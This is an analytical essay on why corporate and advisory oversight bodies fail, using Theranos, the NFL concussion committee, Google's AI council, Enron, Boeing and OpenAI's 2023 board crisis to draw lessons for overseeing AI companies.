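Later studies link co-opted boards to both harms and benefits. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* (Hasan and Miah, 2025) reviewed 30 studies, several of which linked co-opted boards to misconduct or to misstatements in company accounts. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that co-opted boards were less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially when a co-opted director sat on the committee that set the pay. *The bright side of co‐opted boards*, however, presents evidence that such boards promote innovation, because managers who feel safe in their jobs can take risks.

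The favorable finding is little reassurance about a safety body. Shareholders may well gain when a secure chief executive takes bigger risks on research, because they can spread their money over many companies and accept some failures. The public can't diversify away the harm from a dangerous product, and a safety body exists to slow down some of the projects that a friendly board would allow.

A chief executive may also prefer directors who know less. In Wagner's model (*Director independence as strategic behavior*, 2007), competent directors help the chief executive make better decisions, but loyalty is easier to obtain from a less competent board. A chief executive who wants approval more than help may choose people who are impressive in some other field instead of experts.

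### Theranos and its board of statesmen

Theranos was an American startup that claimed to run hundreds of blood tests from a few drops of blood. Elizabeth Holmes founded it in 2003 and ran it as chief executive. In July 2011 she met George Shultz, a former secretary of state. The meeting was planned for ten minutes but lasted two and a half hours, according to *A singular board at Theranos* (Parloff, 2014). Shultz was struck by what he called her "purity of motivation" and joined the board that month. Within three years, nearly all the other outside directors were people who had been introduced to the company through him.

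They included Henry Kissinger, another former secretary of state; William Perry, a former secretary of defense; two former senators; a retired admiral, Gary Roughead; and a retired Marine general, James Mattis. Two of the twelve directors in October 2015 had medical training, and only one of them, the surgeon and former senator Bill Frist, was still licensed to practice. Reingold (2015), in *Theranos’ board*, counted six retired government officials with no medical or technological experience, whose average age was 80. Nobody on the board had formal expertise in accounting or auditing. Theranos replied that the directors included a former head of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a renowned engineer, and that it also had a medical advisory board.

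In the same month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos did not use its own device, the Edison, for most of its tests. According to MedCity News, a senior employee said the Edison ran 15 of the 240 tests the company offered, while other manufacturers' machines ran the rest. Shultz and Roughead later testified in an investor's lawsuit that they had believed the device could do everything. "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me," Shultz said (Bloomberg, 2017). By March 2017, Theranos had still not commissioned an outside investigation of the allegations (Axios, 2017).

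The US Securities and Exchange Commission charged Theranos, Holmes and the company's former president with raising more than $700 million through what it called an elaborate, years-long fraud (SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018)). In January 2022, a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

The directors of Theranos had something to gain. Mattis received $150,000 a year and 500,000 stock options, a large fee for a director who admitted that he had no background in laboratory testing and couldn't judge the product (KTVU's *Former Secretary of Defense James Mattis testifies in Theranos trial*). But he had also put $85,000 of his own savings into the company, and he testified that he had offered to serve for nothing because he believed in what Holmes was doing (Court TV's *Former US defense secretary testifies in Holmes fraud trial*).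 This makes it more likely that he was sincere, but his investment also gave him a financial reason to hope that the doubters were wrong.

How the directors were recruited probably explains more than what they were paid. Holmes convinced one eminent man, who then vouched for her to his friends. When ten outside directors come through the same introduction, their support for a company is closer to one judgment that nine people accepted than to ten separate judgments. This could go wrong even if none of them was a fool or a grifter. A specialist in laboratory medicine would have been more likely to ask which machine ran each test and how its results compared with a standard laboratory's.

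Medical training alone was evidently not enough, since the two doctors on the board didn't stop the fraud. The directors could not have overruled Holmes for long, because her shares gave her "almost complete voting control", according to the regulator's complaint (SEC (2018)). They could still have asked questions without a majority of the votes.

After the newspaper's report, Theranos moved several of the statesmen to a board of counselors and set up a separate medical board of four, according to Kokalitcheva (2015). Holmes said the change put in writing how the company had operated for years. If so, the company had already been treating its directors as advisers. Theranos later announced that it would retire the counselors in 2017. Around the same time, the public learned that Riley Bechtel, who was just leaving the board, had invested in the company, according to Entrepreneur's *Theranos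 Is Getting Rid of High-Profile Board Members*.

### The football league's brain-injury committee

The US National Football League (NFL) had a different problem with expertise. In 1994 its commissioner, Paul Tagliabue, set up a Mild Traumatic Brain Injury Committee to study concussion and chose Elliot Pellman as chair. Pellman was the New York Jets' team doctor and a rheumatologist, a specialist in joints and related diseases.

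Unlike the Theranos board, the committee had relevant specialists, including a neurologist and a neuropsychologist. But many of its members worked for NFL teams as doctors or trainers. Their posts brought them income and standing in sports medicine, and the teams that employed them wanted injured players back on the field. A finding that concussions do lasting damage would have been expensive for the league and awkward for the doctors who had sent players back into games.

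From 2003 the committee published more than a dozen papers in the journal *Neurosurgery*. In one, it found no evidence that repeated concussions had cumulative effects in NFL players. In another, it concluded that players who returned to the same game after a concussion ran no significant risk of a second injury. In 2005, the pathologist Bennet Omalu and his colleagues described a degenerative brain disease in a deceased NFL player. Pellman and two other committee members asked the journal to retract their paper, but it did not.

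The committee's data were also incomplete. Schwarz, Bogdanich and Williams (2016) reported in The New York Times that the committee claimed in its papers to have included every concussion that team doctors diagnosed from 1996 to 2001, but left out more than 100. The league answered that it had not required teams to submit their data and that not all had done so. That answer may be honest, but it doesn't explain why the committee described the data as complete.

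Pellman gave up the chair in 2007, and his two successors resigned in 2009. That December, a league spokesman acknowledged that concussions can lead to long-term problems.

We can't tell from this record whether the members knowingly played down the danger. They may have believed their own papers, since people often believe what suits their employer. A better-qualified chair might have helped, but Ira Casson, the neurologist who succeeded Pellman as co-chair, defended the same conclusions. So it makes sense to ask whether each expert can judge the risk, and also who would dislike an honest answer. The people who understand an AI company's model best often work for the company, used to work there, or hope it will fund their research. Excluding all of them would leave a body that knows too little, so it seems better to include some, keep them a minority, and put their interests on record.

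### Google's advisory council

Google tried to assemble a varied group for its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which it announced on 26 March 2019. The council was to advise on difficult questions such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. Google picked eight members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioral economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, an applied mathematician
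- De Kai, a researcher on machine translation
- Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information
- William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

The council's members were to meet four times that year. In Vox, Kelsey Piper called a seat on the council an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that four meetings would be enough to understand what Google was doing.

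The protest was mostly about James. She had spoken against a bill to extend civil rights protections to gay and transgender people, and her foundation took a hard line on immigration. Some critics also objected to Gibbens because of military uses of drones. On 30 March Acquisti announced he would not serve, saying the council was not the right forum for him. Two days later a group of Google employees published a petition to remove James, and more than two thousand employees signed it. They accused the company of valuing "proximity to power" over the well-being of transgender people and immigrants. Floridi called James's appointment a grave error and hoped she would resign, but he stayed. Bryson also stayed and defended taking part.

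Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it and before it had met. The company said the council could not function as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. James wrote in The Washington Post that she had wanted to help and had been met with hostility. Bryson gave her view in the title of a blog post, *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (the council's initials).

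Bryson had a point, because the council, despite having little power, would have given several people who knew the subject a regular chance to question Google, and Google did not replace it with another outside council of the same kind. Axon's board could not compel its company either, but that same year it had persuaded Axon not to put face recognition on its body cameras. But nobody knows whether Google would have listened. It dropped the council after a week of bad press, so perhaps it would not have accepted much advice that was expensive to follow.

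Most of the eight had clear qualifications in AI or its ethics. James, a prominent conservative, had run the federal government's personnel agency but had no evident background in AI. Her selection looks like an attempt at political balance, because Republican politicians were accusing Google of bias at the time. Google did not give this as its reason for choosing her.

There is a case for political balance on questions that have no technical answer, such as what a chatbot should say about abortion. A panel whose members all vote the same way will have trouble persuading anyone else that it is fair. Balance helps much less in judging whether a model can help someone build a weapon, because that depends on tests and on people who can interpret them. Google gave its council both sorts of question, and it would have done better to look for conservatives who had worked on technology policy. That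 might not have satisfied the employees, who objected mainly to James's views and influence and only secondarily to her qualifications.

The affair is weak evidence about whether the council had opportunists or ideologues on it, because the members never did any work that could be judged. James had taken no position in a meeting, and the academics had no chance to show whether they would push back. The affair is better evidence about how members are selected. Google appointed all eight without a public process that could have brought out the objections earlier. It also had no agreed procedure for deciding whether one member should go, so it could only keep everyone or close the council.

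### What a member can gain

Pay is the easiest gain to measure, but some councils are unpaid, and on many others pay matters less than the opportunities the seat leads to. Readers can use the following table to check a particular member. The filings in the last column are American.

| Possible gain | How it could soften a member | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | The member fears losing a well-paid seat | A listed company's annual proxy statement; a share prospectus; a nonprofit's yearly tax return, Form 990 |
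| Shares or options | A delayed product lowers the value of the member's own holdings | The same company filings, and reports of directors' trades |
| Contracts for the member's other business | The company can withhold work | The section on related-party transactions in company filings |
| Research money | A laboratory or institute comes to depend on the company | Funding and conflict-of-interest statements in papers; a university's or charity's list of donors |
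| Standing and access | The member wants to stay welcome among important people | Seldom in any filing; biographies and speaking engagements give hints |
| A later job | The member avoids offending a possible employer | Company announcements and later biographies; a waiting period in the mandate, if there is one |

A private company has to publish much less than a listed one, and an advisory council's pay is usually disclosed only by choice. A reader can ask the company about each member's fee, any shares, and other dealings with it. A refusal doesn't prove that something is wrong, though it is hard to see what harm an answer would do.

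Some of these gains can't be judged until years later. A former trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust later became an executive at the company. Such a job may be a reward for compliance, or the company may have hired someone it had come to respect, and outsiders can't tell which. A waiting period of a year or two between leaving the oversight body and joining the company would reduce the suspicion and have few drawbacks. Money can also go to the company. In 2017, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant that came with a board seat.

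Refusing to pay members doesn't solve the problem. It favors people who are rich, retired or supported by another employer, and it makes it easier for members to put in only a few hours. A fixed fee for real work, with no shares and no bonus, seems the least bad arrangement. If members can keep the fee for a full term regardless of how they vote, it pays for their time without rewarding them for agreeing with the company.

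Concern for their reputations can make directors stricter as well as more lenient. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Biased Boards* (2024), some chief executives consider their boards too aggressive and mainly interested in protecting their own reputations. A famous scientist on a safety committee may fear being remembered for approving a disaster. That fear is useful, but it gives the member little reason to worry about failures that the public couldn't trace to the committee.

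### Why sincere people also end up without influence

Many people who work on ethics at technology companies are employees with no seat on any board. Interviews with them suggest how someone can hold such a post for years, believe in it and change very little.

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed people they call ethics owners, whose job is to deal with ethical problems inside technology companies. They describe three habits of thought that constrain this work. Companies tend to trust that talented engineers can work out ethics for themselves, which leaves little room for outside knowledge. Companies also prefer problems that have technical solutions, so a checklist or a software tool is more welcome than a question about whether to build the product. Finally, they treat the market as a limit, so an ethics owner has to argue that doing the right thing is also good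 for business, or at least not too bad for it.

An ethics owner who fights all three will probably get nowhere. One who adapts can get small changes accepted, but gradually stops raising objections the company would reject. This takes no bribes or threats, because they learn which proposals succeed, as any competent employee does. After some years, an outsider may struggle to distinguish their work from that of someone who never cared about ethics.

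Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed workers whose task was to bring AI ethics into product development. The workers struggled to get attention because teams organized their time around launches. Managers rewarded what they could measure, and ethical improvements are hard to measure. Companies also reorganized their teams often, so an ethics worker who had spent months winning a product group's trust might have to start again with new people. Raising a problem was personally risky, especially for people from marginalized backgrounds.

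These studies rely on what the workers said about themselves, and people whose projects fail tend to blame their surroundings. Someone who took the job for the salary would be unlikely to say so in an interview. The findings also apply more directly to internal groups, such as Microsoft's Aether Committee, than to outside directors, who don't depend on a manager for promotion. But part-time outsiders face some of the same difficulties, including launch dates set by others and contacts who change teams between meetings.

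A company could address the obstacles that Ali and colleagues describe by letting ethics staff delay a launch, judging managers partly on the problems they fix, and protecting people who report problems. If it has done none of this, replacing its ethics staff with more determined people will probably produce little besides more resignations. The charge of opportunism becomes much more plausible if the company has taken all these steps and the staff still never object to anything.

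## What the body is told

Even a willing and qualified member can object only to problems they know about. Most members are part-time and learn most of what they know from the managers they oversee. Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, had well-qualified directors, including a former accounting professor who had been dean of Stanford's business school. The board held five regular meetings a year, and board and committee sessions usually lasted one to two hours, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002). If every committee met each time, a director on three committees spent about 20 to 40 hours a year in regular meetings. The company had more than 20,000 employees, but the directors routinely dealt with fewer than a dozen senior officers.

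A briefing can mislead an oversight body even if no manager lies. Managers decide what goes into it, and they use it to argue for the plans they want approved. They may leave out a problem they hope to fix before the next meeting. A member who spends forty hours a year on the company is unlikely to notice what is missing.

Several arrangements give members other ways to get information. A right to documents lets them read a test report instead of a manager's summary. If the head of safety reports to them directly, no executive can tone the message down first. An adviser whom the body hires and pays can tell them when a technical explanation makes no sense. A whistleblower line lets employees go around a manager who won't pass on a complaint. Meeting without executives lets members admit to one another that they are worried. But these arrangements help only if members use them, and Enron's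 directors could have learned a great deal by asking questions.

### Enron and the finance chief's partnerships

In 1999 Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer, proposed to set up and run private investment funds, the LJM partnerships, that would buy assets Enron wanted off its books and make its accounts look better. Fastow would be on both sides of every deal. He knew how badly Enron wanted to sell, and he would profit if LJM paid too little. Enron's code of conduct prohibited such arrangements unless the chief executive found that they did not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, the chief executive, agreed to waive the rule and asked the board to ratify his decision.

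Enron's board ratified three such waivers in 1999 and 2000. It ratified the first in a one-hour telephone meeting, three days after the directors received the proposal by fax. At the same meeting they also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. A month earlier, an accountant at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had asked his colleague David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve such a scheme. Duncan agreed that it was a bad idea, but Andersen eventually accepted it.

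The directors saw the conflict of interest and relied on controls to contain it. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and its chief risk officer, Richard Buy, were to approve every deal, and the board's audit committee would review the year's deals each February. In October 2000 Fastow told directors that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, was approving the deals too. The directors then added a quarterly review by the finance committee and asked the compensation committee to find out what Fastow was earning from LJM.

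After the bankruptcy, a committee of Enron's board under William Powers investigated how these controls had worked. *Enron* (Baird and Picker 2002), a set of university course readings, reprints the part of the Powers report on oversight. Skilling told the investigators that he had little or no role in individual deals. Causey thought his job was mainly to check that the right people had signed. The approval form came with its boxes already ticked. In at least 13 deals with Fastow's fund, Enron's negotiators worked under Fastow.

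The directors could have discovered this by checking a few deals. For its review in February 2000, the audit committee received a single sheet that listed eight deals and described each in ten words or fewer. Members spent 15 to 30 minutes on it according to the Senate, or 10 to 15 according to the Powers report. They never asked for any of the approval forms, though most were only a few pages long. The finance committee did its quarterly review only once. When no report arrived for the following meeting, its chairman, Herbert Winokur, assumed there had been no deals.

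Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the compensation committee, tried to find out about Fastow's pay. He twice asked Enron's compensation officer for the outside income of all the top executives, without naming Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. She did not provide it, and he stopped asking. A year later, after The Wall Street Journal wrote about the partnerships, he and another director telephoned Fastow, who told them he had made $45 million. LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. Enron put Fastow on leave the next day.

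The table compares what managers and auditors withheld with what the directors knew or could have asked for. The Raptors were financing vehicles backed by Enron's own stock. Enron used them with LJM to offset investment losses in its accounts.

| Subject | What managers or auditors withheld | What directors knew or could have requested |
|---|---|---|
| LJM's deals | The list for 1999 omitted two of ten deals, and the list for 2000 omitted assets that Enron had bought back | The approval forms; the 2000 list also named four Raptors, though directors say they knew of only three |
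| LJM's profits | Fastow projected a return of about 18 percent in May 2000 and gave LJM's investors a far higher figure in October | LJM's report to its investors |
| The Raptors | By early 2001 two of them owed Enron $175 million more than they could pay, and by March the gap was about $500 million | A presentation on the first Raptor that put "accounting scrutiny" at the top of its list of risks |
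| The auditor's doubts | Fourteen Andersen partners discussed their concerns about LJM in February 2001, but there is no evidence that Andersen passed these on to the audit committee a week later | Earlier Andersen briefings that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high-risk |

The audit committee apparently met Andersen that month without Enron's managers present and asked whether the firm had any concerns. So Enron's board did use one of the recommended arrangements, but the arrangement failed because the auditors kept quiet.

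All 13 directors whom the Senate's investigators interviewed denied that they had failed in their duties. Winokur argued that nobody could blame them for problems that others had concealed. That is a fair defense for the gap in the Raptors, which Causey and Buy could see in a daily report that the directors never received. It doesn't work for Fastow's pay, because the board had decided to check it and two directors learned the amount in a single telephone call.

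The Powers report similarly concluded that the board was at fault for scrutinizing the deals too little, though not for failing to act on information withheld from it. Andersen's managing partner dismissed the report as a "self-review" that shielded Enron's leadership and board, according to CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002). His criticism of the report's origins had some basis, since Winokur sat on the Powers committee, although he took no part in its judgments on the board. But the report also blamed Andersen, which gave the firm a reason to attack it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, which was independent of Enron, was harsher on the directors and found that "much of what was wrong" had not been concealed from them. The subcommittee's evidence is weaker on what Andersen said in its briefings, because some of it came from Andersen's lawyers, and the audit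 committee's chairman remembered the auditors sounding comfortable.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS forced the plane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had told pilots very little about it. Boeing's stockholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), the Delaware judge's ruling on whether the case could proceed, sets out the facts as the stockholders alleged them, drawing on Boeing's internal documents.

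According to the stockholders, no committee of Boeing's board was responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The audit committee handled risk, but it never discussed the 737 MAX's safety from the plane's development until regulators grounded it. Boeing had an internal Safety Review Board, run by middle managers, but it had no way to report to the directors. In the summer of 2018, an engineer at the 737 MAX factory wrote to his managers that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane. Some such complaints reached senior management, but none reached the board.

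After the first crash, Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, waited a week to contact the directors. His email did not mention the MCAS software. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Boeing had withheld information about it, and a director forwarded a news summary to Muilenburg, expecting him to brief the board. Muilenburg told the directors that the article was "categorically false". The board first met about the crash on 23 November, in an optional call without minutes. Management's notes for the call explained MCAS, so the directors had probably heard of it by then. At its regular meeting in December, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, the board decided to postpone any investigation of its own, and the second plane crashed 13 days later.

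Delaware directors can be personally liable for failing to oversee a company, under a doctrine named after the Caremark case of 1996. Stockholders must show that the directors made no good-faith effort to set up a reporting system for a central risk, or that they consciously ignored a warning sign. Carelessness is not enough. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* quotes a description of such claims as "possibly the most difficult theory" in corporate law. Plaintiffs have nevertheless overcome this difficulty in a case where the court treated food safety as "mission critical". Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, count the Boeing ruling among several in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after a product safety disaster.

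Zurn found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of failure, and allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. She also reasoned, as quoted in Weil's *Boeing Decision Underscores Need for Board Oversight* (2021), that if the board's papers contain nothing in the directors' favor, one may reasonably infer that nothing of the kind exists. If directors discuss safety informally and keep no record, a court may therefore infer that they never discussed it.

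In their *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)*, the directors replied that the ruling came early in the case and rested on a partial record. They settled in November 2021, before the allegations were tested at trial. Their insurers paid $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety.

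Boeing's board had begun to change before the ruling. In April 2019 it created a temporary committee on airplane policies, and in August a permanent one on safety. But more than half of the temporary committee's 18 fact-finding sessions had only one director present. In January 2024, more than four years after the permanent committee began work, a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because bolts were missing. A reporting line to the board can't guarantee good workmanship, and it can inform the board only of problems that someone in the factory has noticed and written down.

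A court could apply the same reasoning to an AI company, since model safety is about as central to its business as airplane safety is to Boeing's. But the Caremark duty protects the company and its stockholders, so it covers harm to the public only as far as that harm also hurts the company.

### What OpenAI's directors say they were not told

In November 2023 OpenAI had six directors, three of whom worked there: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The three outside directors depended heavily on them for information. When the board dismissed Altman, it cited a lack of candor but gave no examples.

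Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, said on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies, and that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

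Altman said that he disagreed significantly with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dismissal, wrote in The Economist that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That explains why managers may not have thought the launch worth mentioning, but it doesn't contradict Toner. OpenAI said that Altman's ownership of the fund was temporary and that he had no financial interest in it. Even if that is true, the directors needed to know about his role to judge how independent he was.

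The complaint about safety processes is the most serious, because outside directors can't easily observe those processes. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the board a joint safety panel with Microsoft had approved three disputed additions to OpenAI's GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. The mistake may have been innocent, but it shows why directors' right to see documents matters.

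In October 2025, Sutskever gave a sworn deposition in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He said he had kept it from Altman because he feared Altman would make the matter disappear. He also acknowledged that much of his material came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked all of it with the people involved. So the outside directors did have an informant, but part of what he told them was secondhand. An investigator of their own could have tested the accusations before they acted.

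OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety, and concluded that his conduct had not required it. Fried and Reiter think the directors apparently did act at least partly for the safety mission (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, 2026). OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed Toner's examples.

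### Clinical trials, where the committee knows more than the sponsor

Medical researchers have found a way to make an oversight body better informed than the organization it oversees. In many large drug trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, and the sponsor doesn't see how the two groups are doing. At set times, a statistician sends the results for each group to a data monitoring committee, made up of a few doctors and statisticians with no stake in the drug, and the committee recommends whether to continue the trial. Its members usually agree in advance how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping, because a short run of deaths in one group can be chance.

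The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed the value of this arrangement. Many patients have irregular extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, and doctors widely prescribed them because they believed this would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the trial to test that belief. The final count for the two drugs appeared in The New England Journal of Medicine in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months.

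| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 | 26 |
| Share who died | 8.3% | 3.5% |

The drugs affected the heartbeat as intended, but they more than doubled the risk of death. The risk rose by 4.8 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. No doctor in the trial could have seen this, because each knew of only a few deaths, expected some among heart patients, and did not know which treatment each patient was getting. The monitoring committee could compare the groups. In April 1989, well before the trial's planned end, it recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute agreed.

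The committee could only give advice, like an advisory board. But a sponsor that ignored the advice would have to explain to doctors and patients why it was continuing a trial its own experts considered deadly.

AI companies can't copy all of this. Their own engineers run most safety tests and see the results first, and no single number is as clear as a count of deaths. But a company could have its testers send full results to the oversight body on fixed dates, at the same time as to management, and the body could write down beforehand which results would lead it to oppose a release. Managers could still see the results, but both steps would make it harder for them to soften bad news before it reached the body.

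### Signs that a body is poorly informed

Minutes and briefing papers are usually confidential. The Boeing stockholders could cite the board's papers in detail because they had gone to court. Other outsiders have to rely on charters, public statements and what members are willing to say. Several things should worry them:

- The body's charter doesn't mention the risk that matters most at the company, or gives members no right to documents and staff.
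- Everything the members hear comes through an executive who would lose money or standing from a delay.
- Members learned about a serious incident from the press.
- The body has no adviser of its own and never meets without executives.
- Nobody at the company can explain how an employee's safety complaint would reach a member.
- After an incident, members repeat management's account before anyone else has investigated.

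Learning of an incident from the press is probably the most telling of these, because it shows that the reporting system has already failed at least once. A good charter is weaker evidence that a body is well informed. Enron's audit committee had a charter that required it to assess the company's internal controls and the quality of its financial reporting, yet members settled for a one-page list. It is more useful to ask a member when they last requested a document that management had not offered, and whether they got it. A member can usually answer that without revealing what the document said.

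## Who can overrule or remove the body

An oversight body can have the legal power to make a decision but be unable to keep it in force. Legal power comes from a charter, a contract or a statute, and a court will uphold it. But whether the decision lasts depends on those the company can't do without, such as its engineers, its investors and the firm that supplies its computers. If enough of them refuse to accept it, the body's members have to reverse the decision or let the company collapse. OpenAI's directors faced that choice in November 2023, within days of dismissing Sam Altman.

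### The board's legal position

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it set up a for-profit company to attract investors, who agreed to a cap on their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control of both. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation", according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review (2025). A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote out its directors, and normally only the directors and the state attorney general can sue over a breach of the directors' duties.

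The directors chose their own successors, so early donors and contacts still shaped the board long after OpenAI had outgrown them. Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and the funder's head, Holden Karnofsky, took the board seat that came with the grant. He left in 2021, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, became a director the same year. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined in November 2018, according to Piedmont Exedra's report on her testimony. The third outside director was Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer website Quora.

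Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, although it had invested more than $13 billion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*. That was over 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant, which had bought far more formal influence.

Three other directors left during 2023, and the board did not replace them. That left six, so four votes made a majority. On 17 November D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman. Sutskever told him on a video call. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026) takes this account from a book by the journalist Karen Hao. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, the president, lost his board seat and quit.

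### How staff and Microsoft reversed the decision

Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He was on calls for more than twelve hours a day, according to the New Yorker investigation that thezvi summarized in *OpenAI #16*. The directors had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid, and they added very little in private.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the phrase about candor "just didn't sort of suffice" for a company so closely tied to his own. He asked directors for specifics, got no clear answer, and described the affair as "amateur city", according to Courthouse News. Nadella planned to hire Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from founding a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft then announced that it would employ everyone at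 OpenAI, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

Microsoft's offer to hire all of OpenAI's staff made their threat to resign much more believable. Employees who threaten to quit over a management dispute usually risk their income, and a board can wait for them to calm down. OpenAI's staff could leave together and keep working with the same colleagues under the same boss, using the computers Microsoft already supplied.

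The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been preparing a sale in which outside investors would buy shares from employees. After the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. *Amoral Drift* describes this as a rise of nearly 300 percent, but it is about 176 percent. An employee whose shares were worth $1 million at the earlier valuation could expect about $2.8 million if the sale went ahead, and perhaps nothing if it didn't.

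More than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Fan and Nguyen count nearly 670 of 700 employees, while other sources count about 700 of 770, perhaps because more people had signed by then. According to 中国企业家杂志, Murati signed first, although she had complained to the board about Altman's management. Sutskever, who had told Altman that he was fired, also signed.

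The directors could have stood by their vote. By the higher count, they would have been left in charge of about 70 people, and Microsoft, OpenAI's supplier, had just offered to hire the rest. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. Four days after the vote, the directors used their legal power to reverse their decision and agreed to take Altman back. No court, regulator or shareholder had overruled them.

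Toner and McCauley resigned, and Sutskever lost his seat. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman regained his seat in March 2024. Microsoft also helped choose the new directors. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates, vetoed at least two and favored others, one of whom later joined the board, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. Nadella described Microsoft's input as suggestions, but they were hard to turn down because Microsoft had just offered jobs to OpenAI's entire workforce.

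WilmerHale, the law firm that found no need to remove Altman, concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. The firm also said the directors had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or notice to the people the company depended on, and had not expected to destabilize the company. Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had not explained how the firm reached its view of Altman and had not shared the report even inside the company, according to The Decoder. Their objection is fair, because the board that commissioned the review owed its position to Altman's return. The finding about the old board's discretion is easier to believe, because if anything it went against the new board's interest.

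### Amoral drift and the need for capital

*Amoral Drift* offers a general explanation for what happened. The term comes from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how companies gradually give up their social purpose under market pressure.

In their model, a buyer offers shareholders a high price for a "clean" company and plans to make it more profitable by doing harm. A shareholder with a conscience weighs the price against the harm, but counts the harm only in proportion to the chance that their own choice decides the sale. Someone who would give up $10,000 to prevent the harm, and has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the sale, acts as though preventing it were worth one cent. So most shareholders sell, including many who would rather the company stayed clean. Managers who fear such a buyer adopt the harmful strategy first. Directors who believe they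 have a duty to maximize profit may adopt it even without a buyer.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as OpenAI did. *Amoral Drift* argues that OpenAI guarded against the wrong people. Startups have little cash, so they pay scarce engineers, and sometimes suppliers, partly in shares or a claim on future profits. The chapter calls these people superstakeholders. They want profit as much as shareholders do, but they can also stop the company from working, which a shareholder with a few percent of the stock usually can't.

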